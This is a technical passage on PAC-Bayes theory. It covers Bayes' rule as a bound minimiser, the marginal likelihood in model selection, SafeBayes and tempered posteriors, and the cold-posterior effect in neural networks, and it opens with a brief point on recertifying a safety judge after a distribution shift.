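5. Will new data come from the same distribution? A certificate for a safety judge assumes that the model it monitors, that model's settings and the mix of users' prompts all stay the same. Adversarial prompts are allowed if the certification data contain them in the same proportion. After a change, the judge needs a new certificate based on newly labelled examples. If nobody used those examples to train or select the judge, an ordinary test-set bound is enough.

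## Bayes' rule as the minimiser of one particular bound

The Bayesian posterior exactly minimises one PAC-Bayes bound, even though the derivation of Bayes' rule involves no bound on the true risk. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) identified this bound in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* and showed that its minimum value depends on the training data only through the marginal likelihood.

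### The algebra

For any loss, the linear bound has its minimum at the Gibbs posterior. With log loss, the likelihood p(S|θ) equals exp(−n r(θ)), so at λ = n the normalising constant is the marginal likelihood:

Z = E_π exp(−n r) = E_π p(S|θ) = p(S).

The formula for the Gibbs posterior then becomes Bayes' rule:

G(θ) = π(θ) exp(−n r(θ)) / Z = π(θ) p(S|θ) / p(S).

By the variational identity, the minimum of the expected training loss plus KL(ρ‖π)/λ is −(1/λ) ln Z, so here

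E_G r + KL(G‖π)/n = −ln p(S)/n.

In the earlier coin example with three heads, the training loss n E_G r is 0.574 nats and the KL divergence is 0.277. Their sum, 0.851, is the negative log of the marginal likelihood, 0.427.

Parts of this result were already known. According to Germain and colleagues, Tong Zhang derived a related family of bounds in 2006 and noted that their minimiser under log loss is the Bayesian posterior. He did not mention the marginal likelihood, and his bounds did not limit the true risk directly. Peter Grünwald stated the identity above in 2012, in a paper on choosing λ for misspecified models, but he did not compute explicit bounds on the true risk, which Germain and colleagues added.

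### What Bayes' rule fixes

A PAC-Bayes learner makes four choices that Bayes' rule has already made:

- **The loss is log loss.** With another loss, the minimiser is still a Gibbs posterior, but Z need not be evidence for a model, as McAlinn and Takanashi warn.
- **The data weight is λ = n.** The theorem allows any λ fixed in advance. With 500 examples and two predictors, the linear bound was smallest near λ = 121.
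- **The trade-off is linear.** The bound depends on ρ only through the sum n E_ρ r + KL(ρ‖π). The binary-KL bound weighs the two terms differently, and its minimiser is a Gibbs posterior whose λ depends on the data.
- **The bounded quantity is the average log loss of single models.** This is the risk of the stochastic predictor, whereas Bayesians usually predict with the averaged predictor, whose log loss is lower by the Jensen gap.

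Catoni's exponential form satisfies the third condition too, because for a fixed λ it is an increasing function of the same sum. For a log loss between a and b, Germain and colleagues write its minimum in terms of the marginal likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Bayesian posterior's true risk is at most

a + (b − a)/(1 − e^(a−b)) × [1 − e^a (δ p(S))^(1/n)].

A higher marginal likelihood always lowers this bound.

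### What λ = n costs the guarantee

At λ = n, the linear bound for the Bayesian posterior is

E_G R ≤ −ln p(S)/n + ln(1/δ)/n + (b − a)²/8.

The last term comes from Hoeffding's lemma and does not shrink as n grows. Germain and colleagues give it as (b − a)²/2, which is four times as large. Their proof lets the difference between a predictor's true risk and its loss range from a − b to b − a, an interval of length 2(b − a). But for any one predictor the true risk is fixed, so the difference ranges over an interval of length b − a. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) gives the smaller constant.

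The exponential form is tighter but does not converge to the true risk either. For a loss between 0 and 1 and an empirical risk of 0.10, it tends to

(1 − e^(−0.10)) / (1 − e^(−1)) = 0.095/0.632 = 0.15

as the KL and confidence terms vanish. The linear bound tends to 0.225. The difference between the two forms is much larger for log loss with predicted probabilities clipped at 0.0001, as before. With a training loss of 0.10, the exponential form then tends to 0.88 and the linear bound to 10.7.

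The posterior can be good even when the bound is loose, because the Hoeffding term (b − a)²/8 is the same for every ρ and so doesn't affect the minimiser. Suppose the coin in the example is the biased one and we throw it 10,000 times, getting about 9,000 heads. The posterior puts almost all its weight on the right model, whose true risk is 0.325 nats per throw. The two models' losses range from 0.105 to 2.303, so the Hoeffding term is 0.604 and the linear bound is 0.93, which is worse than the 0.693 that the fair-coin model is certain to achieve.

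A learner can keep this posterior and certify it with a different λ, because the theorem holds for every ρ. With λ = 100, fixed in advance, and δ = 0.05, the KL and confidence terms add 0.037 and the Hoeffding term adds 0.006, so the bound falls to 0.37. The next section covers whether a different λ would also lead to a better posterior.

### Log loss without an upper limit

Clipping changes the model, and some common models cannot do without an unbounded loss. In regression with normal noise, the log loss grows with the square of the prediction error. Germain and colleagues therefore start from a theorem by Alquier and colleagues that leaves the exponential moment as it is:

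E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ]/λ, where Ψ = ln E_π E_S exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))).

Ψ does not depend on ρ, so the learner can find the minimiser without knowing Ψ. To compute the bound, however, the learner needs an upper limit on Ψ. Because Ψ depends on the unknown distribution of the data, any such limit is an assumption about that distribution.

Germain and colleagues consider two assumptions about V, the difference between a predictor's true risk and its loss on one example. V is sub-Gaussian with variance factor s² if ln E exp(tV) is at most t²s²/2 for every t, as for a normal variable. The weaker sub-gamma assumption allows

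ln E exp(tV) ≤ t²s² / (2(1 − ct)) for 0 < t < 1/c,

where the scale c permits a heavier tail. At λ = n, each example contributes with t = 1, and the constant in the bound becomes s²/2 or s²/(2(1 − c)). Neither shrinks with n.

"PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference" tested the sub-gamma bound on synthetic linear regression with 20 features, between 10 and a million examples, and δ = 0.05. The inputs were standard normal, the prior variance of each weight was 0.01, and the model assumed a noise variance of 2 instead of the true 1/9. These settings give s² ≈ 0.280 and c ≈ 0.005, so the bound exceeds the true risk by at least 0.14 nats at any sample size. For comparison, bounds for bounded losses were computed by cropping the log loss to between 1 and 4. The sub-gamma bound was tighter than Catoni's exponential form and than the linear bound with λ = √n. The λ = √n bound converges to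 the true risk but gave good guarantees only from about 100,000 examples. The linear bound with λ = n was between 5.8 and 6.4, above the largest possible loss of 4. With the correct Hoeffding constant, it would have been between 2.4 and 3.0.

The sub-gamma result has a more serious problem. Its proof multiplies n exponential moments that have each been averaged over the prior, as if the n losses were independent. But they all depend on the same θ, so a predictor with a very high true risk raises every factor at once. Shalaeva and colleagues restate the regression result with the condition λ < 1/c. In the experiment 1/c is 200, so λ = n satisfies this condition only when n < 200. For n ≥ 200, Ψ is infinite at λ = n, because exp(λR(θ)) grows faster for large weights than the normal prior's density falls. The plotted values lie above the true risk, but the theorem does not guarantee this when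 n ≥ 200.

Shalaeva and colleagues also derive the exact moment term for the squared loss when inputs and noise are normal. If v is the true risk of a predictor, its errors are normal with variance v, and the sum of their squares follows a chi-squared distribution after rescaling. This gives

Ψ = ln E_π [ exp(λv) / (1 + 2λv/n)^(n/2) ].

The earlier derivation omitted the denominator. For a predictor with v = 1, λ = 10 and n = 1,000, the logarithm of the fraction is 0.099, whereas the numerator alone gives 10. With the denominator included and λ fixed below 1/c, Ψ tends to zero as n grows, and only [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/λ remains.

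To remove this remainder as well, λ has to grow with n, but more slowly. For this case, Shalaeva and colleagues replace the fraction with exp(2λ²v²/n). The average of this expression under a normal prior is infinite because v² grows with the fourth power of the weights, so their argument requires a prior with lighter tails, such as one confined to a bounded region. Even with such a prior, Ψ/n does not vanish at λ = n, the weight that Bayes' rule uses, so the refinement improves the guarantee for regression but does not make it converge at that weight.

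Other bounds assume less about the loss. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) describes several that require only a finite second moment, or finite second and third moments. Another approach allows each predictor θ its own maximum loss κ(θ). *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) uses it to apply Hoeffding's inequality to losses such as cross-entropy, which have no single maximum across all predictors. For example, in logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, the log loss of a weight vector w is at most ‖w‖ + 0.69.

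Using a separate maximum κ(θ) for each predictor still does not justify λ = n. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each predictor's exponential moment by exp(λ²κ(θ)²/(8n)), and bounding Ψ requires averaging this over the prior. If the weights have a normal prior with standard deviation 1, the average is finite only for λ < 2√n, so λ must be below 200 with 10,000 examples.

### Choosing a model by its evidence

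Bayesians often compare models by their marginal likelihoods. Each model has its own parameters and prior, and the one with the highest evidence wins. Germain and colleagues show that this can amount to choosing the lowest PAC-Bayes bound. For L models fixed in advance, a union bound gives each a failure probability of δ/L, and the bound for model i is

constant − ln p(S|model i)/n + ln(L/δ)/n.

If the constant is the same for all models, the model with the highest evidence has the lowest bound.

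They illustrate this with a textbook experiment by Christopher Bishop, which fits polynomials of degree 1 to 7 to 15 noisy points on a sine curve. The evidence was highest for degree 3. The training loss fell sharply from degree 2 to degree 3 and only slightly after that, while the KL term rose with every additional degree, so in this case it penalised more complex models, in line with Occam's razor. The risk on 1,000 test points tended to increase above degree 4.

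The constant can differ between models, however. Under the regression formula for s², adding ten features like those in the experiment would raise the constant by 0.025. With 100 examples, that increase cancels a 2.5-nat advantage in log evidence, so comparing complete bounds may favour a different model than comparing evidence does.

Averaging over the models gives a slightly better bound than choosing one. If the learner treats the choice of model as another parameter, with prior weight 1/L on each model, the sum of the L marginal likelihoods replaces the largest one in the bound. The improvement is at most ln L / n, and it reaches this maximum when all the models have equal marginal likelihoods.

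### When evidence and generalisation disagree

Even when the constants agree, the model with the lowest bound need not have the lowest true risk. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) that the marginal likelihood measures how well the prior predicts the training data, whereas generalisation depends on how well the posterior predicts new data.

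By the chain rule of probability, the log evidence is a sum of n terms, each the log probability of one example given those before it. For the three heads, the predicted probabilities are 0.700, 0.757 and 0.806, and their product, the evidence, is 0.427. The first prediction uses only the prior, but it has the same weight in the sum as the last, which uses all the earlier data. A model that predicts badly at first but learns quickly can therefore have low evidence and still predict well after training.

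For a normal distribution with unknown mean and a wide normal prior on that mean, making the prior's standard deviation ten times larger hardly changes the posterior or the predictions. But it lowers the log evidence by about 2.3 nats and raises the PAC-Bayes bound by 2.3/n, because the posterior is further from the prior.

Lotfi and colleagues also give an example in which the worse model has the higher evidence. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves up to order 9, then compared models of order 9 and order 3, with a standard normal prior on all coefficients. The log evidence was 53.8 for the order-3 model and 28.9 for the order-9 model, so the data were about 65 billion times as probable under the smaller model. But the order-9 model fitted the true curve much better. Its predictions of the next point were already better after 50 examples, although its evidence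 remained lower until there were 297.

The prior caused much of this problem. The true coefficients of the higher-order waves were small, with a standard deviation of 1/d² for order d, but the order-9 model's prior assumed that all of them were about 1 in size. With a prior that matched the true sizes, the same model had about as much evidence as the order-3 model and still predicted accurately.

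Lotfi and colleagues compared 25 convolutional and residual network architectures on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Higher evidence went with higher test accuracy under a narrow prior, but the correlation became negative under wider priors, although the width had little effect on accuracy itself. Tuning the prior's width separately for each layer restored a positive correlation. When only the convolutional networks were considered, tuning one width for the whole network did not restore it.

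This experiment is weaker evidence against the marginal likelihood than the wave example, where the marginal likelihood is exact. Nobody can compute it exactly for such networks, so Lotfi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around one good setting of the weights. If a wider prior includes many equally good settings, this approximation misses all but one of them and underestimates the marginal likelihood.

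People also use the marginal likelihood to tune the prior, which can cause overfitting. Lotfi and colleagues let a small neural network set the prior mean of a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions, and trained the network to maximise the marginal likelihood on 50 points. Outside the range of those points, the predictions were wrong and very confident. The PAC-Bayes bound does not apply here because the data determined the prior, so a high marginal likelihood did not guarantee good predictions. A learner can avoid this problem by giving the tuned quantities their own prior and keeping a distribution over them, so that the KL term includes them.

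### The conditional marginal likelihood and the defence

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues drop the early terms of the sum. This leaves the conditional marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the later examples after learning from the earlier ones. In PAC-Bayes terms, this corresponds to training the prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. In the wave example, the order-9 model ranked first when they conditioned on 85 of the 100 points and averaged over 200 random orders. Across the 25 architectures, the conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with test accuracy for both narrow and wide priors, although the largest convolutional networks were outliers because their predictions were overconfident.

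For the networks, the method is close to ordinary validation. Lotfi and colleagues trained each network on 80% of the training data, used 5% to adjust the width of the approximate posterior, and computed the conditional marginal likelihood on the remaining 15%. They report that the averaged predictor's loss on validation data correlated with test accuracy about as well as the conditional marginal likelihood did. They think the method is most useful for tuning many settings by gradient descent, where standard cross-validation is too slow. In regression and transfer-learning tasks, maximising the conditional marginal likelihood gave better predictions than maximising the full marginal likelihood, mostly when training data were scarce.

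The conditional marginal likelihood can also choose the wrong model. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, separates two reasons for poor predictions: a misspecified model, which remains a problem with any amount of data, and a prior that conflicts with the data, which matters less as data accumulate. If the less misspecified model has the worse prior, it may predict worse than the other model for a long time before it predicts better. Dropping the early terms helps only if this change happens before the cut-off. Kirsch gives a binary regression task in which the conditional marginal likelihood fails for this reason.

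The full marginal likelihood can be defended as a measure of prediction on unseen data, not just of fit to the training data. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that it is equivalent to cross-validation that holds out every possible subset of the data, averages over all subset sizes, and scores the predictions by log probability. But the average includes predictions made from little or no data, so a poor prior can dominate the ranking of models. These predictions matter to someone who will retrain the model on small samples, and much less to someone who will use it only after training on the full dataset.

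*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses the PAC-Bayes result to defend the marginal likelihood, arguing that a high value guarantees good performance on new data if the Bayesian inference is exact. It calls the debate "far from concluded". Lotfi and colleagues accept the theorem but reply that it applies only to models fixed without looking at the data. Setting λ = n weakens the defence further because it loosens the bounds, and the order of two loose bounds does not tell us which model has the lower true risk.

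The marginal likelihood has worked better for comparing datasets. *Position* (2025) describes a PAC-Bayes bound by Valle-Pérez and Louis for networks that fit their training labels perfectly. Its main term is the negative logarithm of the probability of fitting those labels under a prior over functions instead of weights. The bound rises as more labels are replaced with random ones, and it ranks the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the correct order of difficulty. Several measures computed from trained networks failed one of these tests. But these comparisons keep the architecture fixed and vary the data, whereas Lotfi and colleagues object to using the marginal likelihood to choose between models of the same data.

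## Setting the weight between data and prior

With log loss, Bayes' rule fixes the data weight at λ = n, so the temperature T = n/λ is 1. This value has no special status in PAC-Bayes bounds. A warmer posterior (T > 1), which gives the data less weight, predicts better in some problems, and a colder one (T < 1) predicts better in others.

### Two kinds of tempering

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to the power 1/T:

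ρ_T(θ) ∝ π(θ) p(S|θ)^(1/T).

This is the Gibbs posterior for log loss with λ = n/T. Papers on neural networks often temper the prior as well, which gives [π(θ) p(S|θ)]^(1/T). Raising a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ² to the power 1/T changes its variance to Tσ², so tempering both factors is the same as tempering the likelihood alone under a wider or narrower prior.

Tempering the likelihood alone has a different effect from tempering both the likelihood and the prior. Suppose four observations average 1, the noise variance is 1, and the prior for the unknown mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The Bayesian posterior has mean 0.80 and variance 0.20. At T = 0.5, tempering the likelihood alone gives a mean of 0.89 and a variance of 0.11, while tempering both gives 0.80 and 0.10. Lowering T narrows the posterior in both cases, but it moves the posterior towards the data only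 when the likelihood alone is tempered. Below, "tempering" refers to the likelihood alone unless stated otherwise.

In a model with few parameters and plenty of data, T hardly affects the posterior's centre. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2021) proves that the tempered posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate, whether or not the model is correct. Its variance is T times that of the Bayesian posterior, as if the sample size were n/T.

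### Warmer posteriors as insurance

Avella Medina and colleagues use this result to argue for T > 1 when the model may be wrong. They measure the damage by the KL divergence from the correct posterior to the reported one. A one-parameter version shows the reasoning. Suppose both posteriors are normal with equal variance before tempering, and with probability ε the model is wrong and its posterior lies k standard deviations from the correct one. The expected divergence is then

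½[(1 + εk²)/T − 1 + ln T],

which is smallest at T = 1 + εk². With a 1% chance of being 20 standard deviations off, the best temperature is 5, and the expected divergence falls from 2.0 nats to 0.8. As εk² grows, the divergence grows linearly at T = 1 but only logarithmically at the best T.

This argument makes the posterior wider without moving it. It improves the stated uncertainty, but it gives little reason to expect better point predictions.

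### How Bayes' rule can settle on a worse classifier

A more serious problem is that Bayes' rule can give bad predictors more weight than good ones, however much data there is. To apply the rule to classifiers, a learner must turn each one into a probability model, usually by assuming that labels disagree with the classifier at some unknown rate that is the same for every input. Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, construct a problem in which this assumption fails.

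In one version, classifier 0 errs on 10% of inputs. There are also infinitely many other classifiers, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which classify every easy input correctly. On "hard" inputs, which make up 40% of the total, each of these classifiers is right or wrong by an independent coin flip, so each errs on 20% of all inputs.

With 1,000 examples, about 400 are hard, so each bad classifier fits every label with probability 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. The list is infinite, so one of roughly the first 2⁴⁰⁰ bad classifiers probably fits them all. The prior gives classifier k a weight of roughly 1/k, so this lucky classifier has a prior weight of about 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ and a likelihood close to 1. Classifier 0 has a substantial prior weight but makes about 100 errors, and even with the best noise level, 0.1, it gives the labels a probability of only 2⁻⁴⁶⁹. The lucky classifier's posterior weight is therefore about 2⁶⁹ times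 that of classifier 0, apart from smaller corrections, and this factor grows with n.

In general, if the best classifier has error μ, the posterior can concentrate on classifiers with any error below H₂(μ)/2, where H₂ is the binary entropy in bits. For μ = 0.10 this limit is 0.23. The gap between the limit and μ is largest at μ = 0.20, where it is 0.16. A small change to the construction extends the result to the posterior-weighted vote, so averaging over classifiers does not fix the problem. If the prior decreases faster, as 1/k^d, the limit falls to H₂(μ)/(2d).

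With the same prior, a learner who minimises the Occam's razor bound chooses classifier 0 over the lucky classifier. Suppose classifier 0 has a prior weight of 0.1 and δ = 1/n. Its bound is then about 0.17, compared with 0.38 for the lucky classifier. The lucky classifier's prior weight corresponds to 0.4 bits per example, which adds 0.37 to its bound however large n is, far more than the 0.10 reduction in training error. Grünwald and Langford prove that, for any data distribution and any prior that gives every classifier some weight, this learner's error approaches the lowest available.

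Their result is compatible with the standard consistency theorems for Bayesian inference. If one of the models were true, any positive prior weight on it would be enough for consistency. For misspecified models, the theorems typically require either a fairly simple set of classifiers or a set of distributions that contains all its own mixtures, and the construction has neither. Adding the mixtures would make the posterior converge, but possibly to a distribution that classifies worse than classifier 0.

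Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesians do not always convert classifiers in this way. For decision trees, Bayesians usually give each leaf its own noise level, which avoids the misspecification but needs a much larger model.

### Misspecified regression and SafeBayes

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a more ordinary example. Half of the data points lie exactly at (0, 0). In the other half, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and y is noise with mean zero. The best prediction is therefore zero everywhere, and the simplest model contains it. The learner considers polynomials of degree up to 50 and assumes the same noise variance at every x.

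The points at (0, 0) cause Bayes' rule to overfit, even though they lie exactly on the correct curve. With 100 points, the posterior mean is a wiggly curve. In the main experiments, which have many independent inputs, the posterior moves to increasingly complex models as n grows. If the learner drops the points at (0, 0), Bayes' rule works well.

This happens because Bayesian prediction averages over many complex curves, which can pass close to (0, 0) and disagree elsewhere. Their average then predicts confidently at zero and cautiously at other points, which matches the data better than any single model with constant noise can. Bayes' rule favours this mixture because it scores the averaged probabilities. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore say that standard Bayes is fine for someone who wants low log loss. The damage is to squared error and to the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

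Their repair, SafeBayes, chooses T by predicting the data in order. For each T on a grid, the learner

1. computes the tempered posterior from the first i − 1 examples,
2. records the average log loss of its individual models on example i, and
3. adds up these losses for i = 1 to n.

The learner then chooses the T with the lowest total. In the earlier example of a fair and a biased coin, three heads in a row give a total of 0.96 at T = 1 and 1.07 at T = 2, so SafeBayes keeps T = 1.

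In the second step, SafeBayes averages the log losses, while a Bayesian would take the log loss of the average prediction. At T = 1, the log losses of the average predictions sum to the negative log evidence, which is 0.85 for the three heads. The two methods' totals differ by the accumulated Jensen gap, which is small if the posterior has concentrated on models that agree. In the regression problem the models disagree, and SafeBayes chooses T ≈ 2.5. Minimising the log loss of the average prediction instead would leave T close to 1 and hardly improve the predictions. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) likewise warns that standard Bayesian methods cannot learn the temperature from the data.

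SafeBayes considers only T ≥ 1, so it cannot select a cold posterior. It also requires computing a new posterior for every example and every T. Grünwald and van Ommen found that it performed much better than standard Bayes on their misspecified data and hardly worse when the model was correct, but they left open how often real data cause standard Bayes to fail in this way.

### The worst case at each temperature

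Zhu and colleagues calculate how bad the outcome can get at each temperature in noisy binary classification. They study the rule from the section on the Gibbs posterior, which minimises

nH(q) + T KL(ρ‖π),

where q is the empirical risk of the stochastic predictor and H is the binary entropy. They write λ for the weight T, and the earlier section used κ.

This weight is a temperature in the usual sense. If labels disagree with a classifier at rate η, the average log loss of the stochastic predictor is −q ln η − (1 − q) ln(1 − η). This loss is smallest at η = q, where it equals H(q). The rule therefore minimises n times the log loss plus T KL(ρ‖π) over both ρ and the noise level. At T = 1, it chooses the noise level with the highest marginal likelihood and then applies Bayes' rule, which is known as empirical Bayes.

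Suppose some distribution over classifiers has true risk L* below one half and a KL divergence from π that stays bounded as n grows. The learner would like to do as well as this competitor. For large n, two inequalities limit the learner's true risk p. The learner's objective cannot be higher than the competitor's, so H(q) + T KL(ρ‖π)/n ≤ H(L*), and the binary-KL bound gives kl(q, p) ≤ KL(ρ‖π)/n. Both hold up to terms that vanish. Combining them gives

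H(q) + T kl(q, p) ≤ H(L*).

The worst case is the largest p for which some q satisfies this inequality. For T ≤ 1, that q is zero. The left side is then −T ln(1 − p), and so

p ≤ 1 − 2^(−H₂(L*)/T).

For T > 1, the worst case includes some training error, and the limit solves

−(T − 1) ln[p^(T/(T−1)) + (1 − p)^(T/(T−1))] = H(L*).

If an error of 0.10 is achievable, these formulas give the following worst cases.

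| T | Worst-case error as n grows |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.11 |

At T = 1, the learner can therefore end up with nearly three times the achievable error. No sharper general limit is possible, because Zhu and colleagues construct problems that come arbitrarily close to these values, again using one good classifier and infinitely many worse ones. The value of 0.28 exceeds Grünwald and Langford's 0.23 because a classifier whose errors are independent across all inputs fits n labels by chance with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is higher than the 2^(−2pn) of the earlier construction. But the new values apply to the stochastic predictor. The earlier construction needed hard inputs because a vote could cancel independent errors.

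No fixed T removes the excess error completely, so T has to grow with n. For T > 1, the expected excess over L* is at most a constant times

[1/T + T(KL + ln n)/n + √((ln n)³/n)] / (1 − 2L*),

where KL is the competitor's divergence from the prior. The first term penalises too little regularisation and the second too much. They balance at T = √(n/(KL + ln n)), and the excess then shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithms. With 10,000 examples and a competitor 7 nats from the prior, this temperature is about 25, apart from a constant factor. The learner's error approaches L* for any T that grows without limit but stays well below n/ln n. If T grows faster than n, the posterior falls back to the prior.

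A Bayesian can reproduce these warmer posteriors, but only with an unusual prior on the noise level η, proportional to

[(1 − η)^T + η^T]^(−n/T).

For T > 1, this prior peaks at a noise level of one half, where labels are random, and the peak sharpens as the number of labels n grows. Any prior on η that does not change with n leads to the same limit as T = 1.

Full Bayesian inference averages over the noise level instead of choosing one value. Zhu and colleagues show that, with a fixed prior on the noise level, the full posterior can also have a limiting error arbitrarily close to 0.28 when 0.10 is achievable. They have not proved that 0.28 is the worst possible error for the full posterior, or that raising T makes it consistent. The nearest older result is Grünwald and Langford's bound for the Bayesian vote when it predicts examples in order. In the long run, the vote gets at most a fraction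 H₂(L*) of them wrong, which is 0.47 when L* = 0.10.

### Cold posteriors in neural networks

Experiments with neural networks suggest the opposite. Wenzel and colleagues drew attention to the cold-posterior effect in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). They used careful Markov chain sampling and found that predictions from the Bayesian posterior were systematically worse than those of a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Temperatures far below 1 significantly improved the predictions of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

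Later experiments showed that the effect depends on the set-up. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that the same kinds of network can do better at T = 1 than ordinary training and even than ensembles of separately trained networks, including a 50-member ensemble on IMDB film reviews. In these experiments the cold-posterior effect disappeared without data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Augmentation makes it unclear how many observations the likelihood should count. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) describes experiments in which any one of the three factors in its title can produce the effect on its own.

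Curating a dataset can have the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose each annotator independently labels a certain kind of image "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" with probability 0.2, and the dataset keeps only images on which two annotators agree. Among the kept images, the share labelled "cat" is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. This is the original probability squared and normalised, which is what tempering at T = 0.5 gives. A likelihood designed for single annotators gives too little probability to the more common label in such data, and lowering the temperature corrects this.

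Pitas and Arbel (2022), in *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, use the previous section's bound for unbounded losses to explain the effect. The bound's penalty is (T/n)[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ]. At T = 1, maximising the ELBO minimises this bound, but for a finite sample a different T may give a lower value of the bound. Lowering T reduces the weight on the KL term and increases Ψ, which measures how far training losses can fall below true risks.

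A short calculation shows when such a bound favours cooling. Suppose the loss on one example is sub-Gaussian with variance factor s², so that Ψ ≤ λ²s²/(2n). For a given ρ, the best T is then below 1 only if

KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) > ns²/2.

With 60,000 examples, the left side must exceed 30,000 nats if s² = 1, but only 300 nats if s² = 0.01. Cooling therefore tightens the bound when losses vary little and the posterior is far from the prior.

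Pitas and Arbel compared their bound with test log loss on three regression datasets and MNIST, using normal posteriors centred on trained networks. As they changed the temperature T, the bound and the test loss followed curves of similar shape. This supports their account of which temperature works best, but it doesn't show that the bound is tight, because they normalised both curves before comparing them. The bound also contains quantities that a learner cannot know, and they did not bound the sampling error in their estimates. Their explicit formula, for networks approximated by linear functions, applies only when T exceeds 2n times the product of the gradient variance and the prior variance. With 10,000 examples, it applies at T = 1 only if this product is below 0.00005.

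### Underfitting

A posterior can be too cautious in one problem and too confident in another, so misspecification alone does not predict whether cooling will help. Zhang (2024) argues in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* that the cold-posterior effect also requires underfitting. Cooling never raises the average training loss, because the derivative of that loss with respect to 1/T is minus a variance, as in thermodynamic integration. If slight cooling also lowers the test loss, the cooled posterior has lower training and test losses than the Bayesian one. Zhang defines underfitting as the existence of such a posterior.

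The conclusion follows almost directly from this definition, so it does not identify a cause, but it does rule out some explanations. In Zhang's linear regression examples, the exact posterior shows the effect, so approximate sampling is not necessary for it. In another example, a misspecified likelihood causes overfitting, and warming rather than cooling helps. Zhang also shows that slight warming and cooling make no difference only if updating the posterior on one new example leaves the loss on the old training data unchanged on average.

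Zhang further shows that a tempered posterior is always the Bayesian posterior of some other likelihood and prior. For normal noise, the new likelihood has variance Tσ². For two classes, it replaces a predicted probability a with

a^(1/T) / [a^(1/T) + (1 − a)^(1/T)],

so at T = 0.5 a prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.988. The new prior multiplies the old one by the denominator at every training input. This factor is 0.82 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.5 for a prediction of 0.5. Over 100 inputs, a model that always predicts 0.9 for one of the classes gains about 10²¹ times as much prior weight as one that always predicts 0.5, whether or not its predictions are right.

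Zhang considers tempering fully Bayesian for this reason. But the new prior depends on the training inputs and their number, so no one could have stated it as a belief before knowing the inputs. Zhu and colleagues' sample-size-dependent prior has the same drawback, though it favours noisy models, whereas the new prior favours confident ones.

### Cooling to offset a variational approximation

Cooling can also compensate for a poor approximation when the exact posterior is satisfactory. In a wide network, the KL term of the ELBO can outweigh the data, and a mean-field approximation then gives the same predictions as it would without data. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, calculate how much cooling is needed to prevent this in linear networks with one hidden layer of M neurons, as M grows and the dataset stays fixed.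 They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal scale.

At T = 1, the mean of every weight is zero once the number of neurons, M, exceeds a finite threshold. Moving the predictions away from zero increases the KL term by an amount proportional to T√M, while the improvement in fit does not depend on M. The predicted mean therefore stays at zero until T is of order 1/√M. The predictive variance comes from all M neurons and changes only when T is as small as 1/M.

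| How T shrinks | Predicted mean | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than 1/√M | Prior | Prior |
| As 1/√M | Between prior and least squares | Prior |
| Between 1/√M and 1/M | Least squares | Prior |
| As 1/M | Least squares | Between prior and zero |
| Faster than 1/M | Least squares | Zero |

No schedule of this kind recovers both the mean and the variance of the exact posterior. In Zhang and Randrianarisoa's simulation, the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network has mean 1.03 and variance 0.25 at the test input. Cooling as 1/√M, with the right constant, gives the correct mean but a variance of 0.50. Cooling as 1/M can give the correct variance, but the mean is then 2.05, the least-squares value. Earlier work recommended temperatures of order 1/M, which overfit the mean in this model. Zhang and Randrianarisoa leave open whether tempering the prior as well would do better,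 and whether nonlinear networks behave the same way.

### Why warm and cold can both be right

The warm and cold results differ first in how noisy the labels are. In the worst-case formula, the limiting error at low temperatures depends on H₂(L*). At T = 0.1, it is 0.96 when L* = 0.10 but 0.076 when L* = 0.001. If some predictor makes no errors and has enough prior weight, the limit is zero at every fixed temperature. Carefully labelled image datasets are much closer to this case than to 10% noise.

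The priors and sample sizes also differ. Zhu and colleagues give a good competitor a fixed prior probability and let n grow, so the competitor's KL divergence per example goes to zero and there is little reason to set T below 1. A normal prior over the weights of a large network may put very little probability near good networks, and the dataset has a fixed size. A posterior concentrated near good networks then has a large KL divergence from the prior, and at T = 1 this penalty can keep the posterior too close to the prior.

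The two lines of work also measure different losses. The worst-case values are error rates of the stochastic predictor, while experiments on cold posteriors usually evaluate the averaged predictor, often by log loss. The value 0.28 is a limit approached by particular constructions with an unlimited number of worse classifiers that fit the training data by chance. It does not predict what happens on an ordinary dataset, and good results at T = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 do not guarantee that a learner will do well on such constructions.

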